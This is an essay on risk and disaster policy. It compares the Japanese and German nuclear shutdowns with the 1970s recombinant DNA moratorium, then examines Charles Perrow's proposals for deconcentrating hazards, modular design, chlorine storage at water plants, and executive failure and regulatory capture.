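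They found that people used less electricity when it became more expensive, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in the 21 cities they studied, which held 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the national figure would be about 4,500. For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

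The comparison does not show that Japan should have kept its reactors running. The shutdown came too late to save the people who died in the evacuation. Its safety benefit depends on how many deaths it prevented in later accidents, which the study could not measure. Other reactors might have had weaknesses similar to those at Fukushima, so it was reasonable to stop them for inspection. The deaths from cold also depended on who paid for the replacement fuel. The government could have subsidised heating for poor and elderly people while the reactors were closed, though taxpayers would have paid for it.

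### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and began living in people. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria could copy foreign genes carried on plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. The method was simple enough that many laboratories could soon do similar work.

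Berg and ten colleagues responded in July 1974 with a letter in the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They advised caution about a wider group of experiments with animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop them. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines.

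The scientists who signed the letter had no power to enforce it, and they admitted that they had little evidence and were relying on judgements of potential risk. Researchers appear to have complied anyway. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. They kept a few kinds of experiment off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

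The NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, sealed cabinets and treatment of all waste. They also set three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, for the bacteria. EK2 required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama bred a strain that met this standard, partly by making it depend on a chemical that the human gut does not supply.

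Physical barriers work only if people use them properly, while a weakened bacterium should die even if someone spills or swallows it. The guidelines combined the two kinds of containment according to the source of the DNA. Random fragments from a frog or a fish, for example, required P2 and EK2, and those from most mammals required P3 and EK2. Fragments from monkeys or humans required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because they were more likely to contain viruses that could infect people.

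The NIH could withdraw money from scientists who broke the rules, and universities that wanted its grants had to set up committees to check their scientists' work. This gave the NIH considerable power over academic biologists but none over companies that did not take its money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Some local governments acted on their own. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976, and a panel of residents then recommended letting them proceed with extra safeguards.

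Enforcement inside universities was imperfect too. In early 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the copies and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but most of their colleagues learned of the episode only when *Science* reported it that autumn.

### What justified loosening the rules?

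The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments with the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, needed only minimal precautions or were exempt. By then scientists had evidence they had lacked in 1974. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists reviewed studies in which volunteers had swallowed K-12. The bacteria did not settle in the gut, and the specialists concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the strain able to cause an epidemic.

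Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH tested one of the original fears. Under P4 conditions, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The viral DNA was far less infectious inside bacteria than in the virus itself. In 1977, other biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot cut out of the genetic message. Bacteria carrying random animal DNA were therefore less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident.

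The historian Susan Wright challenges this account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that the scientists at the key meetings focused on epidemics caused by K-12 and paid less attention to other hazards, such as harm to laboratory workers. She also argues that competition and commercial interest helped loosen the rules. Both explanations can be true. The safety evidence was good for K-12 but weaker for the other organisms that later revisions covered. Biologists have since done vast numbers of recombinant DNA experiments without a known outbreak. This suggests that the early fears about ordinary experiments were exaggerated, though it is weak evidence about the risk from someone who sets out to make a dangerous organism.

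### Why one decision cost so much more than the other

Germany had to replace a source that supplied about a quarter of its electricity in 2011, and at first it used coal. The biologists delayed a small number of experiments for seven months and had plenty of other work to do. The guidelines that followed were more burdensome. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to go to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a military research centre in England, to try to copy the human insulin gene. The attempt failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. A rival group working with the new company Genentech succeeded that year with DNA it had made chemically, which the guidelines restricted less. Diabetics meanwhile had insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay did them little harm. It would have done much more if the restricted work had been their only source of treatment.

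The NIH could also reverse its decision easily. It revised the guidelines in stages as the evidence came in, and a laboratory that had waited could begin work the next day. Germany, by contrast, gave up the option of restarting its reactors when it let operators begin dismantling them. Japan left many of its reactors in place. Keeping an idle reactor ready costs money, but it lets a government change its mind. *Transition from fossil fuels to nuclear and renewable energy* reports that of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident, 33 were still operable and 12 of those had restarted by the end of 2023. Two more restarted in late 2024, including one at Onagawa that had been idle for more than thirteen years.

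Germany could close its nuclear plants without other countries' agreement, although it later agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. But it could close only its own plants, so part of the danger remained. France continued to run the Cattenom plant near the German border, and an accident there could contaminate German land. The biologists needed cooperation from laboratories in many countries, but few people had the skills at first, and most of them depended on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion. Berg later warned that this kind of agreement becomes much harder once corporate scientists dominate a field. The biologists' agreement also did not bind governments. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

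The seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research gave scientists time to organise, but it produced very little of the evidence. Most of the useful tests came later, when scientists could work under restrictions. They could put a feared gene into a weakened bacterium and give it to a few mice in a sealed laboratory. Nuclear engineers can test valves and cooling systems, but they cannot stage a full accident at a working plant beside a town to see how many people it would harm. Engineers and economists learned a good deal from Germany's reactor closures about running a grid without those reactors, but the closures could not show whether the reactors would ever have had a serious accident.

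## When does splitting up a hazard make people safer?

Societies keep many of the hazards that worried Perrow, and in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007) he proposed reducing the harm that any one disaster could do. He wanted governments to keep trying to prevent disasters, limit the damage with measures such as building codes, and send help afterwards, but he expected these efforts to fall short because they depend on organisations that will sometimes fail. One of his examples was the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which he thought was a model agency in the mid-1990s. Within about a decade, the government had cut its budget for natural disasters, taken away its authority to coordinate emergency responses and staffed it with inexperienced political appointees.

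Perrow advised people to "shrink the targets". A leak from a smaller tank of poison will usually kill fewer people, even if inspectors miss the fault and ambulances come late. This holds whether a flood, an operator's mistake or a bomb causes the leak. Perrow thought Americans exaggerated the threat from terrorists, and he said he would recommend all of the same measures even if that threat disappeared.

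### What Perrow wanted to break up

Perrow called his remedy deconcentration. He applied it to hazardous energy and materials, such as explosives, poisons, dry brush and the water behind dams, and also to populations and to economic and political power. Danger rises when many people live on a flood plain or an exposed coast, especially near large stores of fuel or chemicals. Economic and political power matters because, in his view, large firms win looser regulation and then gather more hazardous material in one place, often near a city.

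Chlorine gas was one of Perrow's main examples. Railways carried it through American cities in 90-ton tank cars, and he wrote that a release could endanger up to seven million people. According to security researcher Paul Stockton's (2007) review of *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow wanted to keep these trains away from major cities and put less chlorine in each shipment. He also wanted chemical plants to hold smaller stocks and use less toxic substances. He thought New Orleans could have remained the country's largest port with a third of the 450,000 people it had before Hurricane Katrina, and would have been much easier to defend and evacuate.

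Perrow proposed breaking up the electricity companies. In 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Perrow blamed the industry's growing concentration for poor management of the grid, and thought that reversing it would barely reduce efficiency. But breaking up the companies would not by itself disconnect their power lines. A connected grid lets one region draw on another's power when its own plants fail, which prevents many small blackouts, but it also lets a large failure spread. Smaller owners might trim the trees more carefully, but engineers would still have to decide how tightly to connect their networks.

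A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, makes many of the same proposals as the book but treats reactors as an exception. It says existing nuclear plants "cannot be deconcentrated or downsized" and recommends using antitrust law to reduce their owners' political power. After the Fukushima disaster, Perrow (2011), in *来自福岛的教训* ("Lessons from Fukushima"), argued that regulators should have made companies spread their reactors over more sites. The two positions are compatible because a company planning six reactors can build them at six sites, even though it cannot divide a reactor that is already working.

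Perrow saw limits to splitting up hazards. Even small towns are at risk in an epidemic, and he thought biological and radiological weapons could cause such widespread devastation that the size of the target would not matter. Dividing a stock of germs among ten laboratories would not protect people if a single escape could start a pandemic.

### How modules contain a failure

Some hazards come more from how parts connect than from the amount of dangerous material. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommended modular design for these hazards. A module is a part of a system that does its own work and connects to the rest at only a few points. The parts inside a module may depend heavily on one another, but a failure inside one module should not spread to others. In *Imprisoning Complexity in Modules*, the economist Richard Langlois (2023) describes complexity in such a system as "effectively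 imprisoned within subsystems".

In normal accident theory's terms, modules reduce both interactive complexity and tight coupling. They also make testing easier, because engineers can test each module alone and then its connections, whereas they can test an integrated system only as a whole. Perrow's examples included banking. After the crash that began the Great Depression, American law separated commercial banks from investment banks, which kept some losses from risky investments away from ordinary deposits. In 1999 Congress let the same firm do both kinds of business, and Perrow thought this magnified the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis.

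In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) acknowledged that integrated designs are often cheaper and faster to build because nobody has to design complicated connections between modules. They can also keep competitors' products out, which he thought was one reason Microsoft preferred an integrated design for Windows. But he worried that an intruder who got into one application might then reach the core of the operating system, and that power companies and chemical plants were linking their control systems to office computers that ran Windows.

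Part of Perrow's evidence came from Alan MacCormack and colleagues, who measured how far a change in one component of a program affected other components. The effects spread less in open-source programs written by scattered volunteers than in similar programs written by teams working in one place. But programmers can also choose a modular design. The Mozilla web browser was more modular than the open-source system Linux after a major rewrite intended to make Mozilla simpler. These studies measured how easily people could change the software. Perrow inferred that modular programs would also resist attacks better, which is plausible, but MacCormack's group had not tested it.

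In the 2012 essay, Perrow wrote that some systems, such as existing nuclear plants, could not be made modular or decentralised and "simply should be abandoned because of their catastrophic potential". This is too strict as a general rule. Perrow had listed dams among the concentrations that people can do little about, but he did not call for the removal of every large dam. The rule works better when combined with the cost of alternatives from his earlier chart. Society would then abandon a system only if it could do enormous harm, it could not be split up and people could manage without it.

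His word "existing" also allows for new designs. Several companies are developing small modular reactors, each of which holds less fuel than a standard reactor and produces less heat after shutdown. But "modular" mainly means that a factory can build the parts, and some plans put several reactors in one building. Whether sharing a building is safer than having one large reactor depends on whether a single event could damage all the small ones.

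### One 90-ton tank or nine 10-ton tanks

Suppose a plant keeps 90 tons of chlorine in one tank, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of releasing everything. The owner replaces it with nine 10-ton tanks, each with the same 1 per cent chance. On average the plant will still release 0.9 tons a year, because 1 per cent of 90 is the same as nine times 1 per cent of 10. The chance of at least one release in a year rises from 1 per cent to 1 − 0.99^9, or about 8.6 per cent. But if the tanks fail independently, the chance that all nine empty in the same year is 0.01^9, or one in a billion billion.

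Replacing one 90-ton tank with nine 10-ton tanks, each with the same 1 per cent chance a year of releasing its contents, increases the expected number of accidents but leaves the expected tonnage released unchanged. The case for splitting the store therefore depends on harm growing faster than the amount released. If harm grows with the square of the amount, a 90-ton release does 8,100 units of harm and a 10-ton release does 100. The expected harm is then 81 units a year from the single tank (1 per cent of 8,100) and 9 from the nine small ones (nine times 1 per cent of 100).

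Harm may not grow with the square of the amount. If it grows as the amount raised to some power *k*, dividing a store into *n* equal parts multiplies the expected harm by *n*^(1−*k*). Splitting the store therefore reduces expected harm when *k* is more than 1, leaves it unchanged when *k* is 1, and increases it when *k* is less than 1. For example, if harm grew with the square root of the amount, the expected harm from the nine tanks would be three times that from the single tank.

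The harm from a gas release could grow faster or slower than the amount released. A small cloud may thin out before it reaches the site's fence, while a large one may cover a neighbourhood and fill every hospital in the area, so at first harm can grow much faster than the amount. But once a cloud is large enough to kill nearly everyone nearby, more gas may add fewer deaths per ton. Splitting a store of gas is most useful when each part is too small to hurt anyone outside the site.

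Nine tanks also have nine sets of valves, and workers must connect and disconnect more hoses. If harm grows with the square of the amount, splitting is still worthwhile unless each small tank is at least nine times as likely to fail as the large one. If harm grows only in proportion to the amount, splitting makes the plant more dangerous whenever each small tank is more likely to fail than the large one.

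### When all the parts fail together

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that the tanks fail independently. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a flood that reaches all nine tanks or a batch of faulty valves. The table shows what happens if a tenth of each tank's yearly risk (0.1 per cent), or all of it, comes from a cause that empties every tank. Harm again grows with the square of the amount, and the tanks stand side by side.

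| | One 90-ton tank | Nine tanks, independent | Nine tanks, a tenth of the risk shared | Nine tanks, all of the risk shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of any release in a year | 1% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 1% |
| Average tons released a year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a 90-ton release in a year | 1% | Almost zero | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected harm a year | 81 | 9 | About 16 | 81 |

A small shared risk nearly doubles the expected harm from the nine tanks and brings the chance of a 90-ton release back to one in a thousand. If the whole risk is shared, the owner has paid for nine tanks without making anyone safer.

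Placing the tanks far apart can limit the harm even when their failures are not independent. If the nine tanks stood in nine different towns, a bad batch of valves might still empty them all in the same week, but each town would face only 10 tons of gas. The expected harm would stay at about 9 units, unless the towns relied on the same hospitals or emergency crews.

Fukushima Daiichi had six reactors on one site. The earthquake cut off outside power, the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. Perrow claimed that putting six reactors together had increased the danger six-fold. By the arithmetic of the tanks, this is true of the most harm that one event could do, but not of the expected number of damaged reactors, because a tsunami would be just as likely to hit each reactor if the six were on separate, equally exposed sites. If those sites were all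 on the same stretch of coast, one tsunami could still hit several of them.

The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi was, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. Having reactors close together can even help. One generator at Fukushima Daiichi's sixth reactor survived the flood, and the staff used it to power the fifth reactor as well.

Distance does not protect computers from a fault in software they share. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. The computers belonged to thousands of separate organisations, but they all ran Windows and CrowdStrike's software. Perrow had warned about this kind of "monoculture" in computing. In 2011 he was less alarmed than he had been in his book, and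 explained that attackers had not done more damage partly because computers on the internet had such varied security software, firewalls and networks. This variety acted as a kind of unplanned modularity.

The law article *Ghost in the Network* accepts that an organisation with several operating systems may give attackers more weaknesses to find, just as storing chlorine in nine tanks creates more places for it to leak. But an attacker who breaks into one system is less likely to bring down all of them.

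### Water plants give up chlorine gas

American water utilities provide the best practical test of Perrow's advice on chemicals. Many that used chlorine gas to kill germs stopped using it instead of dividing their stocks. Most wastewater plants that switched chose sodium hypochlorite, a strong liquid bleach that does not form a large poisonous cloud when it spills.

The Blue Plains plant, four miles from the Capitol, treats sewage for Washington and its suburbs. Military neighbours and campaigners had been urging it to give up chlorine gas since 1991. By 11 September 2001 it had begun a slow conversion, but it still had at least six 90-ton rail cars of chlorine and sulphur dioxide on site. According to *Fearing Attack, Blue Plains Ceases Toxic Chemical Use* (Leonnig and Hsu, 2001), managers asked the Environmental Protection Agency whether they could temporarily stop disinfecting sewage.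 Officials discouraged this and suggested protecting the tanks with, for example, concrete barriers. The engineers instead put together a temporary bleach system and moved the rail cars out at night under guard.

*Preventing Chemical Terrorism* (2011), George Hawkins's testimony to Congress as the utility's general manager, reports that the temporary system was working within 60 days and the permanent one by October 2003. The conversion cost $16.4 million. Yearly chemical costs rose from about $800,000 to more than $2 million, but bleach reduced accidents and the training workers needed. Hawkins said the change removed the threat of harm for 1.7 million people living near the plant.

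That is roughly $10 a person to build the system and 70 cents a person each year to run it. But 1.7 million overstates how many people a single release could have harmed, because such figures usually count everyone within a certain distance, and wind would carry the gas in only some directions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targets for Terrorists* quotes a Homeland Security official who told Congress in 2005 that the most dangerous chemical site in the country could kill fewer than 10,000 people. Hawkins mentioned a train crash that year in rural Graniteville, South Carolina, which released chlorine gas that killed nine people and injured at least 529.

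The change at Blue Plains looks worthwhile even with more modest estimates of the harm. It would cost about $40 million over twenty years. At $8 million per life, the value implied by the German study, it would need to save five lives. A one-in-a-thousand chance, over those twenty years, of a release that killed 5,000 people would be enough to justify it.

A 2007 study by the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that other large wastewater plants had spent or expected to spend between about $650,000 and just over $13 million each on new equipment. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2008), the auditors contacted 206 plants and found that 41 per cent were still using chlorine gas in 2006. About a quarter of those planned to stop. Hawkins cited an informal survey by a trade association in 2009, in which 66 per cent of the utilities that replied no longer used the gas. Neither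 survey used a random sample, but both suggest that many utilities could do without the gas.

The wider chemical industry changed much less. The Center for American Progress (2006), a think tank, counted 284 facilities in 47 states that had switched to safer chemicals or processes or moved to safer places, and estimated that at least 30 million people were no longer at risk from them. The survey covered only facilities that had stopped reporting extremely hazardous substances to the government, so it did not measure how many others had tried to change and failed. It found that at least 225 plants had switched since the 2001 attacks. The New York Times reporter Eric Lipton called this a tiny fraction of the roughly 14,000 plants that held large amounts of such substances. Two years later, the Center's *Chemical Security 101* listed 303 high-hazard facilities that could still make similar changes,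 with 110 million people living within range.

### The storage limit at Institute, West Virginia

A company can promise to store less of a dangerous chemical. Perrow (2011), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes such a promise by Union Carbide. The company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, used methyl isocyanate, the gas that had leaked from its Bhopal plant. Soon after Bhopal, the federal workplace safety agency inspected the Institute plant and found nothing seriously wrong. Nine months later the plant had a similar accident. The gas was less toxic and the wind was favourable, but some 135 people went to hospital. The agency returned, found numerous violations and imposed a small fine, and Union Carbide promised to keep only the small amounts of methyl isocyanate it needed for production.

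According to Perrow, the company soon went back to storing large quantities. The chemical firm Bayer later took over the plant, where an explosion in 2008 killed two workers and could have released 4,000 gallons of the gas. Perrow says the safety agency appears not to have noticed that the plant was breaking the limit. He used the case to criticise the regulator, but it also shows a weakness in his remedy. A plant can refill a half-empty tank in days, and storing more is convenient because production can continue when a delivery is late. At Blue Plains, going back to chlorine gas would have meant rebuilding equipment and bringing rail cars through Washington again, where people would have noticed them. Agreeing to leave a large tank partly empty reduces the hazard much less than removing it, and inspectors have to keep checking for as long as the tank exists.

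### Does the danger just move somewhere else?

A review of Perrow's book in American Scientist (2008) objected that reducing density would only "transfer the risks and vulnerabilities geographically, economically or temporally", without making people less vulnerable. The reviewer added that Perrow had ignored the forces that put people and industry in dangerous places, such as historical patterns of settlement.

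The objection is strongest against rerouting trains. A longer route around a city may mean more derailments, and the towns along it take on a risk that the city used to bear. Fewer people would probably die if a tank car ruptured, but rural people can still die, as they did in Graniteville. Perrow had criticised risk assessors for ignoring who bears a risk, so he could not defend rerouting by counting total deaths alone. Similarly, people who leave New Orleans are safer only if they move somewhere less exposed.

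Switching to bleach also moves some of the danger elsewhere. According to Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine*, industrial bleach is only about 14 per cent chlorine. Replacing one 90-ton rail car of chlorine would therefore take about 640 tons of bleach, or some 32 lorries carrying 20 tons each. Each extra journey carries a small risk of a road accident. If the bleach manufacturer receives chlorine by rail, the tank cars go to its factory instead of the water plant. Manufacturers that start from salt avoid this problem because they make the chlorine where they use it.

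The reviewer's objection is right about measures that send the same quantity of a substance past other people's homes, but it is wrong as a general claim. A few more lorry accidents are less dangerous than a chlorine cloud over Washington, and part of what the utility transferred was a financial cost, which it could spread over two million customers. Environmentalists put the increase at Blue Plains at 25 to 50 cents on a monthly bill. Dividing a hazard can also reduce the total harm, as in the example of the nine tanks.

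### Who would make companies do it?

Perrow expected industry to resist, and he thought Congress would not impose his measures until it reformed campaign finance. The physicist Lewis Branscomb objected in *Risky business* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2007) that executives with other priorities and governments that fail to regulate will not reduce the size of the targets either. He proposed rebuilding trust between government and industry instead. But it is easier to persuade a company once to remove a tank than to keep it running the tank safely for forty years, so deconcentration may succeed where continuous good management would not.

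Stockton agreed that electoral reform was unlikely to come soon, but Congress was already acting without it. In 2007 both houses voted to stop the federal government from overriding stricter state rules on chemical plants, despite opposition from the industry and the White House. He suggested that the sponsors succeeded by presenting the rules as a matter of national security. He offered this only as a hypothesis, because Democrats had also just taken control of Congress. Blue Plains fits his explanation fairly well. Ten years of complaints about accidents had led to a slow conversion there, but the urgent part was finished in two months once people feared an attack.

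The security argument did less to change what companies stored. Stockton found none of Perrow's proposals for chlorine trains in the government's rail security plan, which focused on measures such as secure storage areas and fewer unattended tank cars. The plan for information technology did not propose reducing the dominance of Windows, and it described Microsoft as a partner in developing security policy. The later federal standards for chemical sites exempted water utilities and, according to Security Magazine, did not require any facility to look for safer chemicals. Hawkins opposed a federal requirement for water plants, saying that local conditions differed and that many plants were switching anyway. The Washington Aqueduct, which treats the capital's drinking water, took longer to switch. DC WASA (2009), the utility that distributes the water, announced that the Aqueduct would stop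 using chlorine gas in January 2010, more than eight years after Blue Plains had sent its rail cars away.

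## What follows if executives, and not systems, cause most disasters?

Perrow's case for giving up nuclear power began with the claim that some accidents happen however hard people try to prevent them. He later decided that most of the great industrial disasters he had written about were not accidents of this kind. His 2012 essay *Getting to Catastrophe* described a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" and several failures still interact to bring the system down. Five disasters did not fit this description: the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the meltdowns at Fukushima. Perrow blamed management for all five and wrote that complexity and tight coupling had contributed to them but had not caused them.

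Perrow had been moving towards this view for years. *Accidents, Normal* already called Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* avoidable, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. Late in 2011, *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (Perrow, 2011) still used the Fukushima disaster to illustrate the unpredictable, cascading disasters that normal accidents produce. He changed his mind a year later, after the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), had, by his account, admitted that it knew of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chose to ignore them.

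### The warnings before Fukushima

Three weeks after the disaster, Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, listed warnings that he thought Tepco and the government had ignored. The plant's designers had expected waves of at most 10.5 feet, so a site on a 13-foot cliff seemed safe. The wave that struck in March 2011 was 30 to 46 feet high. An earthquake in 1993 had sent a 30-foot tsunami onto Japan's west coast, and in 2002 a Japanese engineering group warned about the danger. In 2003 a member of parliament, worried that the plant was required to withstand a wave of only 19 feet, raised the matter with Tepco at least 20 times. A seismologist resigned from a nuclear safety board in 2006 because he thought it was neglecting earthquakes and tsunamis. The government's safety guidelines first mentioned tsunamis that year, and merely recommended that utilities take them into account.

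Tepco's emergency generators were reportedly in a basement that could flood. Perrow thought protecting them would have barely reduced the profits of a plant that had long since paid for itself.

These warnings show that people outside the company saw the danger, but they are weaker evidence of what its top managers knew and decided. Perrow also quotes a nuclear engineer who ran the plant in the late 1990s and said the thought of a tsunami "never crossed my mind". That sounds like ignorance, though he was speaking of a time before most of the warnings. An independent panel, whose findings appeared in *Fukushima in review* (2012), judged the company and the government "thoroughly unprepared on almost every level", but either ignorance or a deliberate gamble would explain that.

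Perrow defended the people at Three Mile Island by saying that only hindsight picks out the one report that mattered among thousands. Tepco's managers could use the same defense for a single warning from an engineering group, but hardly for a member of parliament who came back 20 times. Fukushima is therefore a strong case of bad management, though the evidence that executives knowingly accepted the danger rests mainly on the company's later admission, as Perrow reports it.

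### Did they know?

In *The Next Catastrophe*, Perrow used the term "executive failure" for cases in which top managers make deliberate, knowing choices that harm the organisation, its customers or its surroundings. He distinguished this from ordinary organisational failure, in which people do their jobs badly or the jobs demand more than they can give. Such executives do not want a disaster, but they ignore the warnings of their own experienced staff. His clearest example was the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, where he says the chief executive overrode his staff's warnings, forced them into unsafe practices and nearly caused a meltdown.

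He admitted that the label was controversial, because an executive failure looks much like a mistaken strategy from outside. Usually only a court case produces enough evidence to tell them apart, as it did at Millstone and at the energy company Enron. He believed that George W. Bush's administration had committed an executive failure by neglecting terrorism before 11 September 2001, but conceded he could not prove it. By this standard, the five cases on the 2012 list are management failures, and only some of them may have been executive failures.

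Training may help executives who misjudged a risk, but those who understood it and went ahead need a reason to fear the consequences. This is why Perrow had little patience with the advice to improve an organisation's "safety culture". Investigators blamed NASA's culture after the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, but that diagnosis did not prevent the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, which investigators again blamed on culture. Perrow suspected that cultures stay bad because an effective safety culture would threaten other interests of the people at the top.

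Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, also blamed executives for the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that leading financiers knew they were exposing their firms, their clients and society to great risks, and that complexity and coupling only made deception easier and the damage wider. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010), in the same volume, instead traced the crisis to unusually high mortgage defaults in a complex, tightly coupled industry.

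### A test that almost no accident passes

Perrow's 2012 criterion, that everyone tried hard, is so demanding that there may be almost no normal accidents. In any large organisation an investigator can find somebody who skipped an inspection or put off a repair. Even Three Mile Island would not qualify. *Accidents, Normal* says that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Yet in April 2011 Perrow used it as his example of an accident that can happen even if everyone plays safe and tries hard. This inconsistency supports the complaint by Leveson and colleagues that the field's key concepts are ambiguous.

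The two statements can be reconciled, because whether people tried hard is a separate question from whether the accident would have happened even if they had. Perrow's point about Three Mile Island was that trying harder would not have been enough. The second question is the better test of a system accident, because it separates the system's properties from the faults of the people running it. By that test, Fukushima was not a system accident, since a higher seawall or generators kept dry would probably have saved the reactors. Three Mile Island was one only if Perrow is right that the manufacturer's unsent warning would not have helped the crew.

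Perrow also gave a good reason to distrust verdicts like his own. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that when investigators find two faults at a wrecked plant, they blame the accident on those faults, and nobody looks at the plants that had the same faults and ran safely. Blaming bad management has the same problem, because many firms ignore warnings and never have a disaster. Something else, such as tight coupling or bad luck, must help determine which firms have one.

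All five disasters on Perrow's list were management failures, but he was listing disasters he had written about, which are not a random sample. Even if they were, and 45 per cent of great disasters were normal accidents, all five would be management failures about 5 per cent of the time (0.55^5). The list makes it likely that management causes many of the worst disasters, but it cannot show that normal accidents cause hardly any.

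### Why firms do not try hard

A nuclear plant can take ten years to build and then run for forty to sixty, but Perrow argued that American managers answer to shareholders who want profits every quarter. That pressure favours riskier designs, less maintenance and lobbying against expensive rules.

Firms can also leave other people to bear the damage. *Accidents, Normal* describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by avoiding claims. It hired more traders and cut the number of inspectors checking the properties it insured. The remaining inspectors had too little time to rate the risks properly, and the company encouraged them to sign up dangerous properties because these brought in more premiums to trade. More fires and explosions followed, but the company still profited overall while the public bore the losses. The article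 also says that petrochemical companies gave their riskiest maintenance work to contractors with poorly trained staff, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics.

Profit cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, and NASA has no shareholders. Officials can face pressure to meet a production target or launch date, much as managers face pressure over quarterly earnings.

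### Regulators, lawsuits and campaign money

Voters can sometimes replace failing executives in government, but a company's workers and neighbours have no vote, and its board tends to appoint people like its own members. Perrow therefore made regulation the main defence, backed by lawsuits against firms that break the rules. He thought better regulation was more likely to succeed than attempts to reform organisations or their executives.

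He wanted governments to restore rules they had weakened since the 1970s and to write new ones for new hazards. He thought national rules should set a minimum that states could exceed. But according to a congressional study he cites, Congress had voted 57 times in five years to override state laws and had passed 27 such measures. He also distrusted voluntary standards. Firms that signed up to them had cut their toxic emissions less than firms that had not, presumably because they expected to escape scrutiny.

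Perrow also hoped that specific laws would let citizens sue. Firms would then need liability insurance, and insurers would charge careless firms more. His own story of the reinsurance company suggests that this will work only where insurers lose money by insuring careless firms.

A regulator should not also promote the industry it regulates. The United States separated the two tasks in 1975, when it created the NRC. At the time of the Fukushima disaster, Japan's main nuclear safety agency still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Perrow urged Japan to separate the two tasks, and it did so in 2012.

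People inside an industry often see trouble first, and Perrow had long wanted nuclear workers to be able to report mistakes without punishment, as pilots could. He accused the NRC of blackballing whistleblowers instead. His worst example was its pursuit of the engineer he considered most responsible for preventing a meltdown at the Davis-Besse plant. That case is less clear than he suggests, because a jury convicted the engineer of misleading the NRC about the reactor's condition. A law that protects whistleblowers has to account for those who may share the blame.

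Perrow did not expect any of this to work while industries could control their regulators. Political scientists use the term regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. In one case Perrow described, the NRC sharply increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico senator who had received large campaign donations from the nuclear industry, then called in the agency's senior officials and threatened to halve its budget unless it reduced inspections, and it did. Perrow also cited a subtler case from the 1970s, when critics warned that the type of reactor used at Fukushima had a weak containment vessel. A senior American official agreed that the design was more dangerous, but said that banning it "could well be the end of nuclear power".

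Perrow calls the Domenici story an anecdote, and he knew that a few such stories prove little. He wrote that somebody can find a regulator's mistake after any accident, so a charge of wholesale failure needs strong evidence of incompetence or collusion. The NRC's staff had also decided on its own to increase inspections, and gave way only when a politician threatened the agency's funding, so this is not quite a case of a captured agency. A regulator with secure funding might have resisted.

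The story explains why Perrow looked to elections for a remedy. He thought politicians needed so much money for television advertising that industry could choose which of them succeeded. In *The Next Catastrophe* he called full public financing of campaigns, or at least serious spending limits, "probably the most important reform". It may help, but the 2007 votes on chemical plants that Stockton described show that some other reforms don't depend on it.

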